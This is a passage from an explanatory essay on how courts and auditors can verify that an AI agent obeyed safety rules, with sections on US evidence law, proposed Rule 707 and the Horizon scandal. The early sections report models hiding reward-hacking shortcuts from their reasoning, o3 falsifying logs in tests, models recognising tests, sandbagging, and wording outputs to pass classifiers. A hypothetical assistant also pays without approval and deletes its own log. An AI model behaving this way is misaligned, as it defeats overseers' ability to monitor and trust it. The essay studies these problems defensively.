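- the share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by the words it used would have thought it had improved. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

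These figures also show how much weight to give reasoning that mentions no shortcut. If honest runs never mention one, such reasoning multiplies the odds that a run was honest by 1/0.112, or about 9, at the start of training and by 1/0.364, or about 2.7, at the end. The figures will differ for other models, so a company that offers such reasoning as evidence should also disclose whether any training penalty could have affected it.

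OpenAI had the same difficulty in a test that pushed o3 to falsify a log. Between the end of ability training and release, misconduct fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about the test. The researchers are still working on ways to tell which. Even visible reasoning was hard to interpret. In their tests, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to supposed oversight outside the scenario, which the researchers noticed only after extensive manual reading.

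Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best at this of the models it had tested, and took that as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was also strong at this, but nobody knew when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A company that relied on that model's reasoning at the time would have overestimated its value as evidence, through no fault of its own.

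An admission in the reasoning is therefore better evidence than the absence of one, but it needs checking too. If the assistant wrote "no approval on file, paying anyway" before the Norden payment, that would be a strong reason to search the approval system. It wouldn't prove that the approval was missing, because the assistant might have misread the file.

### Which evidence needs the model's cooperation

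The table starts with the evidence that depends most on the assistant's cooperation and ends with the evidence that depends on it least:

| Evidence | How the assistant could make it misleading | What the evidence is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Its own report that it followed the rule | Write something false | Telling investigators where to look |
| Its written reasoning | Leave out what actually drove the action | Finding violations that the reasoning admits |
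| Its test scores | Recognise the test and behave differently | Showing how it behaves under conditions like the test |
| Attestation that a guardrail ran | For Rule B, word a dangerous answer so that the classifier passes it | Proving which check ran, whatever the assistant wrote |
| Outside records of its actions | Act through a channel that nobody outside records | Showing what happened, whatever the assistant reported |

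Self-reports need scrutiny first because the same system produces both the conduct and the account of it. In peralice's tests, the grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, and the model's explanations made the grader look mistaken. But the numbers in the code differed from those in the explanations, which showed that the grader was right. Breunig similarly argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. Even an honest model may report inaccurately on itself. In Anthropic's interviews with Opus 5 about its own circumstances, the model's answers often included the caveat that it couldn't introspect reliably.

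The assistant has much less influence over the attested guardrail's verdict for Rule A than for Rule B. For Rule A, it can't make the payment check treat 14,000 as less than 10,000, so it can influence the verdict only if it can write its own approvals. For Rule B, the classifier reads text that the assistant wrote, which gives the assistant some influence over the verdict even though it can't change the classifier's code.

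Outside records, such as the bank's list or the logs kept outside the agent, don't depend on the assistant being honest or even knowing what it did. But test scores can help with sandbagging, which these records miss because it leaves no suspicious payment or stolen file behind. A bank's list, for example, can't show that the assistant noticed a fake invoice and failed to report it.

This order would change if the company were the suspect instead of the model. An independent auditor's test depends heavily on the model behaving the same way under test as in use, but hardly at all on the company's honesty. An attestation from a server in the company's own building depends much more on the company's honesty, because the company has physical access to the machine and the model doesn't. A court should therefore ask whether the company or the model is under suspicion before deciding which record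 to prefer.

### Surprise tests, live samples and internal measurements

Developers can reply that testing is still useful. Auditors can hide tests among real work, sample live conversations, and measure what the model represents internally. These methods all help, but they fail in different ways.

A surprise test works only if it looks real. This is fairly easy for Rule B, because an auditor can reuse real customers' questions about cleaning products, which look much the same in a test as in live use. Testing an agent that makes payments requires a convincing inbox, bank and supplier, or a real account with small sums in it. Google DeepMind's team found it very hard to provoke surprising behaviour without adding drama or some other unnatural detail to the scenario. An auditor can estimate how convincing a test is by mixing its transcripts with real ones and asking a model to sort them. On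 Needham and colleagues' scale, a score near 0.5 would be reassuring. But a suspect model might sandbag on the sorting task as well, so the auditor should use a different model or a probe.

Sampling live use avoids artificial scenarios. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with the company's internal coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates are far below the 20.6% in o3's safety tests, but they come from different models and count only cases that an automated monitor flagged and a person confirmed. They show at most that models rarely write about being graded in ordinary use. OpenAI also warns that a model might infer from a strict privacy setting that nobody is logging its actions. A sample from customers who allow logging might then make the model look better behaved than it is with customers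 who don't.

A search can also miss relevant records. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic first used an agentic search to choose about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, then scanned them. The search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

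That is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but weaker evidence that there were no others. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four known cases about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result is consistent with a detection rate that low at the usual 95% level. All four cases also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually easy to recognise once investigators had seen one. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, so the evidence depends partly on a system whose reliability is in question. A second reviewer from another developer would reduce that dependence.

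Internal measurements, such as probes, can reveal a model's unstated awareness that it is being tested, but only someone with access to the weights can make them. Researchers can also steer the model to suppress that awareness. Google DeepMind's team explains that if a model passes a test and then misbehaves under steering, the misconduct is worth reporting, even though the steering might have caused it. If the model misbehaves at first and improves under steering, that is only weak evidence that it is safe in live use. OpenAI adds that training a model against a probe may teach it to avoid detection, just as training against its written reasoning may. An auditor who relies on a probe should therefore ask whether the developer used it, or something similar, in training.

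These methods work best together when they don't share a weakness. A model that recognises a surprise test may also leave that out of its reasoning, so a clean test result and clean reasoning are weaker evidence together than two independent checks would be. A live sample and the bank's records are a better pair, because recognising a test doesn't help the assistant change either. The road measurements of Volkswagen's cars worked for the same reason, since the engine software couldn't edit the exhaust readings. For Rule A, the bank's list provides a record that the assistant can't edit. For Rule B, the nearest equivalent is the answers customers actually received, if anyone kept them.

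## How United States courts admit machine-generated records

Suppose the company asks its insurer to cover the money it paid to Norden Supplies. The insurance covers fraud only if the company enforced Rule A, and the insurer refuses to pay. The company sues in federal court. Federal courts hear contract disputes like this only when more than $75,000 is at stake, so assume Norden received several payments. The company's main exhibit is one line from the payment log: "11:02, Norden Supplies, 14,000 euros, approved". The judge must admit that line before a jury can weigh it. The Federal Rules of Evidence have no provision for AI systems, so the judge must apply rules designed for paper files, measuring instruments and ordinary computers.

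### Authentication and the certified copy

Relevance is easy to show, because an approval makes it somewhat more likely that the company enforced Rule A. Authentication isn't much harder. Rule 901 requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the company claims, here the payment check's log for 3 June. The judge need not be convinced that it is genuine. The engineer who runs the payment server can usually meet this standard by explaining where the file came from and how she exported it. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the company can also authenticate a machine's record by describing the process that made it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". Unlike English law, the federal rules contain no general presumption that a computer was working properly.

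Since December 2017, the company has been able to submit a signed certificate instead of the engineer's testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The company must give the insurer written notice and a fair chance to inspect the record and the certificate. If June's log has millions of lines, Rule 1006 lets the company present a summary, provided the insurer can examine the originals.

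A certificate under Rule 902(14) normally relies on a hash. A technician hashes the log on the company's server, copies it, hashes the copy and certifies that the two values match. This proves that the exhibit is an exact copy of the file that was on the server that day. If an administrator changed "no approval on file" to "approved" in July and the technician made the copy in August, the hashes would still match. An outside time-stamp would expose the edit, but not an entry that was false from the start. No federal rule requires such a time-stamp.

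A certificate under Rule 902(13) covers more, because the person signing it must certify that the system produces accurate results. But it settles only authenticity. Jesse Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, stresses in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the other side can still object that the output is unreliable.

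### Why machine output is usually not hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion. The automated payment check isn't a person, so the time, payee and amount it recorded are normally not hearsay.

The leading case is *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Agents arrested a man near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the United States. He said he had been on the Mexican side. The agents had taken a GPS reading at the place of arrest, and the prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack at those coordinates, north of the border.

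The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered the satellite picture and the tack separately. The picture, like a photograph, made no assertion. A tack that a person had placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. But if someone had typed in the coordinates and the program had placed the tack, the assertion came from the program rather than a person, so it wasn't hearsay. The judges typed in the coordinates themselves and got an identical tack. They recognised the risks of malfunction and tampering but treated them as questions of authentication. The defendant hadn't objected on authentication grounds, so the court did not rule on whether Google Earth was accurate.

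The word "approved" is less straightforward because it reflects something the finance manager did. Giving permission has legal effect, and courts generally don't treat words with legal effect as hearsay. If the manager had also typed "confirmed bank details by phone", that would be a person's assertion, and the company would need a hearsay exception.

The obvious exception is Rule 803(6), for business records. It applies if someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event, and if the business regularly kept such records as part of its work. The judge can still exclude the record if the insurer shows that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy. A log of every payment fits this exception well, but a report the company writes after the loss to help its case doesn't. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court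 upheld the exclusion of a statement the railway took from a train driver after a fatal accident, because the railway's business was running trains, not litigation.

Missing entries can also be evidence. Under Rule 803(7), the insurer could use the absence of an approval from a regularly kept log to show that nobody approved the payment. If an hour of approvals had been lost, the company could argue that the log was untrustworthy, and the judge and jury would decide how much the gap mattered, whereas Zhao and colleagues would treat the question as "undecidable".

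The hearsay rule may exclude a person's note more readily than one an AI agent invented. Suppose the assistant wrote the note about bank details without ever making a phone call. Furman thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. On that view, the assistant's note would not need the hearsay exception that the manager's would, and the insurer would have to challenge its reliability to keep it out.

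### Reliability and Rule 702

Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert witness must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and results from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. This is a higher standard than authentication requires. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested a method, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it.

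If the company calls an expert who relied on Rule B's classifier to conclude that the cleaning-products answer was safe, the judge will examine the classifier too. A filter as weak as the one Jin and colleagues tested would be hard to defend. But Rule 702 is written for witnesses, so it isn't clear that it applies if the company offers only a certified printout of the classifier's output without calling an expert.

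### Nineteen opinions on machine accuracy

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, surveyed federal opinions from January 2020 to 1 April 2026 and found only nineteen that dealt with authentication under Rule 901(b)(9). In twelve, the court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. Almost all the cases involved fairly complex electronics, such as phones, computers and GPS devices.

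The survey covered written opinions, and judges rarely write one about a log that nobody disputes, so twelve out of nineteen doesn't measure how often courts accept machine records. The rule seems to matter less than its wording suggests. The party offering the evidence relied on the rule in only two of the nineteen cases, while thirteen opinions mentioned the testimony of a witness with knowledge. For most logs, testimony from an engineer who can explain the system will probably be enough.

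In these opinions, courts often confused authenticity with reliability. A federal court in Mississippi held that a UPS truck's movement data weren't self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy. A federal court in New York declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages categorically because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their "origins or reliability". A Louisiana court drew on *Lizarraga-Tirado*, in which the Ninth Circuit had written that anyone facing an authentication objection would have to establish Google Earth's reliability and accuracy. But a screenshot can be authentic even if Google Earth put the location marker in the wrong place.

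The courts were following the text of Rule 901(b)(9), which requires an accurate result. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, has argued for repealing the rule and judging AI evidence by standards of reliability. The committee conceded that the rule was "an odd fit for an authenticity rule" but kept it, partly because parties may need it for simple machines such as electronic scales. While the rule remains in force, the company's certificate should describe how it tested the payment check, because a judge may ask for this at the authentication stage.

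### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules began considering AI evidence in 2023 and published a draft Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The draft would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert whenever they would apply to a witness giving the same evidence. It would exempt simple scientific instruments. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

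On 7 May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. The new version requires notice to the other side and, in ordinary cases, an expert. The judge could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate, only "in exceptional circumstances". The committee didn't advance this version either. It agreed that the changes would require another round of public comment, and decided to consult technical experts at its autumn meeting before asking for one. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

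The committee met in Boston on 15 October. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, had urged it to look beyond the conditions for admission and consider whether anyone could properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The meeting doesn't appear to have moved the rule forward. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing the prominent project", amid concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

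### Whether AI evidence needs its own rule

Supporters of Rule 707 want to close a loophole in the rules for expert testimony. Human experts must show that their methods are reliable, but a party could avoid that requirement by offering an AI system's conclusion through a certificate, or through a technician who "pressed the button" and knows nothing about how the system works. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

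Opponents of the proposal reply that the existing rules are enough. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also considered the proposed rule redundant, and that other critics feared it would lead to a lot of side litigation about admissibility.

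The redundancy argument is hard to reconcile with the text of Rule 702, which begins "A witness who is qualified as an expert", because a printout isn't a witness. A judge could apply the same standard by analogy, but a rule would make that more predictable. The argument that the rule is premature is stronger, because the committee has few examples from civil cases to draft from and AI systems may change considerably before 2029.

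Critics also disagreed about what a rule should contain. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) urged the committee to write standards specifically for machines, because Rule 702 is worded for human experts. Separate standards would create a different problem, because the standard for a classifier's verdict would then depend on whether an expert presented it.

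How much waiting matters depends on what evidence the company offers. If it relies on a hardware attestation, it will almost certainly call an expert anyway, because few jurors could interpret the document unaided. The loophole matters more if the company has an AI system review June's conversations and offers the resulting one-page finding of "no violations" with a certificate.

### Logs, verdicts and the reach of Rule 707

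In both the 2025 and 2026 drafts, the rule applies only if Rule 702 would apply to a witness giving the same evidence. Without that condition, the 2025 draft might have covered even the payment log, because a computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence", as the Washington Legal Foundation pointed out in its comment on that draft (WLF, 2026).

That condition does most of the work, because the new definition of AI is also broad. It covers machine-based systems that, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The payment check decides whether money leaves the bank, so it arguably fits, even though it is only a few lines of ordinary code. But nobody needs expertise to testify that a payment was for 14,000 euros or that an approval was on file. The draft would probably apply as follows:

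| Evidence offered without an expert | Would draft Rule 707 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The log line for Norden Supplies | Almost certainly not | It reports simple facts and no expert opinion |
| A successful check of the log's hash chain | Probably not | The calculation is ordinary arithmetic, not AI |
| An attestation that the classifier ran | Probably not | The hardware makes no prediction or judgement, though a jury would need an expert to explain it |
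| The classifier's "safe" verdict, to show that it returned that verdict | Probably not | The entry records an event |
| The same verdict, to show that the answer was safe | Yes | A person would need knowledge of chemistry to give that opinion |
| An AI reviewer's finding that no answer in June broke Rule B | Yes | The finding is a judgement about many conversations |

A court would therefore treat the same classifier entry differently depending on what the company wants to prove with it. Under the broad reading of Rule B, the company would have to show that the verdict was reliable, but under the narrow reading it would not.

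The note accompanying the draft lists points for judges to consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, which records it keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output. It also lists whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether the other side has had enough information and access. A good evaluation record would help on most of these points. The other side could challenge the company's 3,000 test questions on the first point if none of them concerned cleaning products, and the challenge would be stronger if the model could recognise tests.

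The note advises judges to exclude a system's result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. An expert could overcome that objection by describing how developers trained the system and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. When judges do admit machine-generated evidence, the note suggests they consider warning jurors not to assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

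No American court appears to have ruled yet on whether an attestation, a cryptographic proof or a tamper-evident log shows that a company enforced an AI safety policy. A judge would probably readily find such a record authentic. The harder argument would be over the expert who interprets it. She would have to explain why anyone should trust the chip maker's keys, who had reviewed the measured code, and what could have happened outside the attested machine. If her answers were weak, the judge might limit her testimony, or the jury might give the attestation less weight.

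### Fabricated logs and draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) on deepfakes but is holding it in reserve. A party claiming that generative AI fabricated an exhibit would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The party offering the exhibit would then have to show that the exhibit was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one. The draft's definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text, so the rule would cover a log that a language model invented.

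The draft wouldn't cover a log that an administrator edited by hand. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, explained at the May meeting that it was limited to generative AI because other fakes are much easier to detect. That may be true of video, but a plain text file edited by hand is no easier to detect than one edited by AI. For logs, how easy the record is to alter and who controls it matter much more than whether AI altered it. An outside copy of the log's hash would help the company meet the higher standard in either case.

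The drafters have little experience to guide them so far. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed (1.6%) had faced a deepfake challenge, though that figure can't include fakes that nobody noticed.

### Utah's rule

Utah's legislature added a Rule 707, on "machine-generated evidence", to the state's rules of evidence without waiting for the federal committee. The change passed by a two-thirds vote of each house and took effect on 6 March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026). The rule governs Utah's state courts, so it wouldn't affect the company's federal case against its insurer.

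The Utah court system's advisory committee had delayed any AI rules until the federal ones were complete, as most of the judges it surveyed had advised. Minutes in Utah Courts' *URE Committee Agenda and Materials* (2026) record the complaint that the new rule "largely spells out" Utah's existing rule on experts. The complaint was about drafting conventions, but it also suggests that the rule requires little that Utah didn't already require of human experts. The Utah rule's title uses the phrase "machine-generated", which the federal committee dropped two months later as too broad. Utah judges may therefore be the first to decide how much ordinary computer output such a rule covers.

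### Access to the program

The insurer may want to examine the payment check itself. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered a similar request from a man charged with murder. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how likely a particular person is to have contributed to a mixed DNA sample. The defence wanted the program's source code before a hearing on its reliability. The developer treated the code as a trade secret and offered an inspection on terms the defence considered unworkable. It also argued that reading the code was impractical, because a reviewer covering ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines.

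The appeals court ordered disclosure of the code under a protective order limiting who could see it and how they could use it. It reasoned that validation studies could support the underlying science without showing that the software implemented it correctly. Outsiders had found errors in other DNA programs by examining their code. The defendant still had to show a particular need for access. The court told judges to consider the basis for the request, how specific it was, and whether a protective order could safeguard the company's property.

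Other courts have been less willing to require disclosure. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction based on TrueAllele although the defence never received the source code. It relied on validation studies and the program's acceptance among specialists. It also rejected the argument that the defendant had a constitutional right to confront the source code as a witness, noting that he had been able to cross-examine the program's developer.

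*Pickett* applies easily to Rule A, since an expert could read the code for the payment check in an afternoon. The source code of Rule B's classifier would reveal much less, because the classifier's behaviour comes from its weights. The customer's expert would need to run the classifier on the cleaning-products answer and many variations of it. Asking for supervised testing would therefore be more useful than asking for code, and the company might agree to it more readily.

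### Preserving AI logs

An American company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, even if it normally deletes them after 30 days. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, for example, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The publishers suing OpenAI wanted to look for copies of their articles in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy promises. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, and the court later required OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

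The dispute over the logs continued when *The New York Times* and other news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for the publishers' content. The copyright case remains open. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that, as of November, Judge Sidney Stein was soon to consider whether the training was fair use.

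The May 2025 order didn't apply to customers with zero-data-retention agreements, whose conversations OpenAI doesn't store. But a company that stores nothing may still have to produce evidence. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a file-sharing website argued that its server data existed only briefly in memory and that it had chosen not to log them. The court treated the data as stored information and ordered the site to start preserving them.

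### When the records are missing

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) concerned a 2019 crash in Florida involving a Tesla that was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend. The plaintiffs sought the video and sensor data that the car had recorded, but Tesla said it couldn't find them. The plaintiffs' forensic expert then recovered data from the car's computer showing that the car had sent a crash recording to Tesla's servers within minutes. Tesla had the recording but denied deliberately hiding it. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages.

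The car's computer served the same purpose as the outside log in Dai and colleagues' experiment, but it contradicted a company's account of its records rather than a program's. The payment company's opponents could look for similar traces, such as a customer's signed receipt, a cloud provider's storage bill or a hash on a witness's server. These might show that a missing log once existed. None would reveal the log's contents, but each would make it harder for the company to deny having kept one.

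Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company loses electronic records it should have preserved for a lawsuit, because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and can't replace them from another source. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm, such as allowing the jury to hear about the missing log. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company, only if the company is found to have intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

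In a lawsuit over Google's app store, a judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, which its system deleted after 24 hours unless someone changed a setting. He let the jury infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case. A company that automatically deletes its AI logs after a short period runs the same risk, and turning off deletion for the relevant records is usually simple.

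Rule 37(e) would be harder to apply if an AI assistant deleted its own log. The company could argue that none of its staff intended the loss, which would rule out the severe penalties. But if it had given the assistant permission to delete the log, it would have more trouble showing that it took reasonable steps to preserve it.

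## Legal presumptions about computer records in England and elsewhere

Suppose the payment company is in London and blames its finance manager for the money lost to Norden Supplies. Prosecutors charge the manager with fraud. Their main evidence is the log line "11:02, Norden Supplies, 14,000 euros, approved", which the payment check recorded after a click from the manager's account. The manager denies clicking. An American court would expect the prosecutors to show that the log was authentic, if necessary by proving that the system gives accurate results. Under the presumption of reliability, an English court would assume that the computer worked correctly unless someone produced evidence that it didn't.

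### The repeal of section 69

English law used to require proof that computer evidence was reliable. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless the party offering it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. The Ministry of Justice reproduces the old rule in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

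The courts required little proof that a computer was working properly before they admitted its records. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), it admitted a breath-test result from a machine whose clock was wrong, because the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading.

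In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It argued that most computer errors were either obvious or came from data-entry mistakes, which section 69 didn't address. It also pointed out that people who receive a printout from someone else's computer often can't vouch for the machine. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000. That left the common-law presumption, which judges had developed for devices such as speedometers and traffic lights.

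The manager only needs evidence that the payment check may have failed, and the prosecutors must then prove that it worked. But the manager has to find that evidence, and the company holds the source code, the fault reports and the list of people who could write to the approval system.

The presumption is also hard to apply to an AI system. Rule B's classifier can work as designed and still let a dangerous answer through, so presuming that it worked supports only the narrow reading of Rule B.

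### How Horizon created debts

Horizon is the accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The technology company Fujitsu built and ran it. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who manage most branches, entered each sale and cash delivery. Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold, and the sub-postmaster counted what was there:

shortfall = cash Horizon expected − cash counted

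An error in the first figure creates a shortfall even if nobody has taken any money. In 2015 a sub-postmistress using the Dalmellington branch's system tried to record a delivery of £8,000. The screen appeared to freeze and she pressed the key several times. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short.

Horizon had no button that sub-postmasters could use to dispute a shortfall. They could pay it, agree to owe it, or declare that the cash was there when it wasn't. Many chose the last option so they could open the next morning, and some later faced charges of false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, so the organisation that claimed the money also investigated the loss and decided what to disclose.

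In *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019), a civil case brought by more than 500 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could add, change or delete a branch's transactions remotely. In the older version, they could insert entries that looked as though the branch had made them. The Post Office had publicly denied for years that anyone could do this without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

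Fujitsu also kept an audit copy of the transactions, protected with checksums, which are similar to the hashes in a tamper-evident log. A matching checksum showed that nobody had altered the stored copy, but not whether the branch or a Fujitsu engineer had entered a transaction, or whether a recorded £32,000 should have been £8,000.

### Why defendants could not rebut the presumption

A sub-postmaster could see a shortfall on the Horizon screen but not what had caused it. Fujitsu recorded known faults in an internal error log, which defendants didn't have. Fujitsu could also extract detailed transaction records from the audit copy, but the Post Office often didn't ask for them, even when a defendant blamed Horizon.

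Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010 and called an expert witness. Three days before the trial, the Post Office's lawyers received a report of a bug in the newer version of Horizon that made accounts disagree, but they didn't disclose it. The bug hadn't necessarily affected her branch, which had used the older version, but disclosing it would have undermined the claim that Horizon was robust. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

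In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for it had known about bugs and hadn't told the courts. The people appealing against their convictions received a copy of that advice in 2020. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It found that the Post Office had in effect "sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss and leaving defendants to prove that there was none. Parliament quashed hundreds of other convictions by statute in 2024.

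Sir Wyn Williams, the chair of the public inquiry, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. The report concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the older version could make errors, but that the Post Office still maintained, for practical purposes, the fiction that its data were always accurate. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them.

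The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. Keeping section 69 might not have prevented them, because a requirement to prove reliability protects a defendant only if someone can test the proof. A Fujitsu employee could have met the requirement by signing a statement that Horizon was working, and Fujitsu employees did sign such statements. Years after the repeal, the company's standard witness statement still followed the wording of section 69, including the assurance that the computer had been operating properly. When a Fujitsu witness used this wording in the 2019 trial, the judge found that it came from a company template.

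Even a very reliable system can produce weak evidence in the cases that reach court, because the presumption rests on how computers usually behave and prosecutions start from unusual results. Suppose a network has 10,000 branches, each producing one set of accounts a month, or 120,000 a year in total. If a bug creates a large false shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000, there will be 12 false shortfalls a year. If 12 thefts also cause shortfalls that year, half of the shortfalls investigators see will be false, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time.

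The same problem could arise over Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband faced a longer wait. When Beamish first raised Capture, the Post Office said it had no information on the system. In June, an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe (Flinders, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, 2026).

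### Attempts to change the English rule

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as emails, photographs and breathalyser readouts.

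The Norden entry falls on both sides of that line, because the check captured a click and also determined that the click was a valid approval for this payment. The assistant's answer about cleaning products is hard to classify for a different reason. It looks like a text message, which the ministry would leave out, but the ministry describes such messages as communications between people, and software generated this one. A workable definition would have to apply to each fact that a party wants to prove, because a single log line can contain both kinds of evidence.

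The consultation closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have reinstated section 69. The law-reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on the amendment, partly because of the prospect of AI and deepfakes in criminal cases (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could be an "enormous obstacle" for defendants. But she objected that section 69 would now cover text messages, medical records and printouts from the driver-licensing agency, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She saw a stronger case for reform where a conviction rested solely or mainly on computer evidence.

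Chakrabarti returned in March with a narrower text, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence in any of three situations:

- nobody challenged it
- the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it
- the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable

This largely answered the objection about routine evidence, since an undisputed text message would need no proof. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, added that other countries were stricter and their courts still functioned. He relied on a letter from Levitt, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process. A summary in a letter is weak evidence of how those systems work in practice, but it counts against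 the prediction of a standstill.

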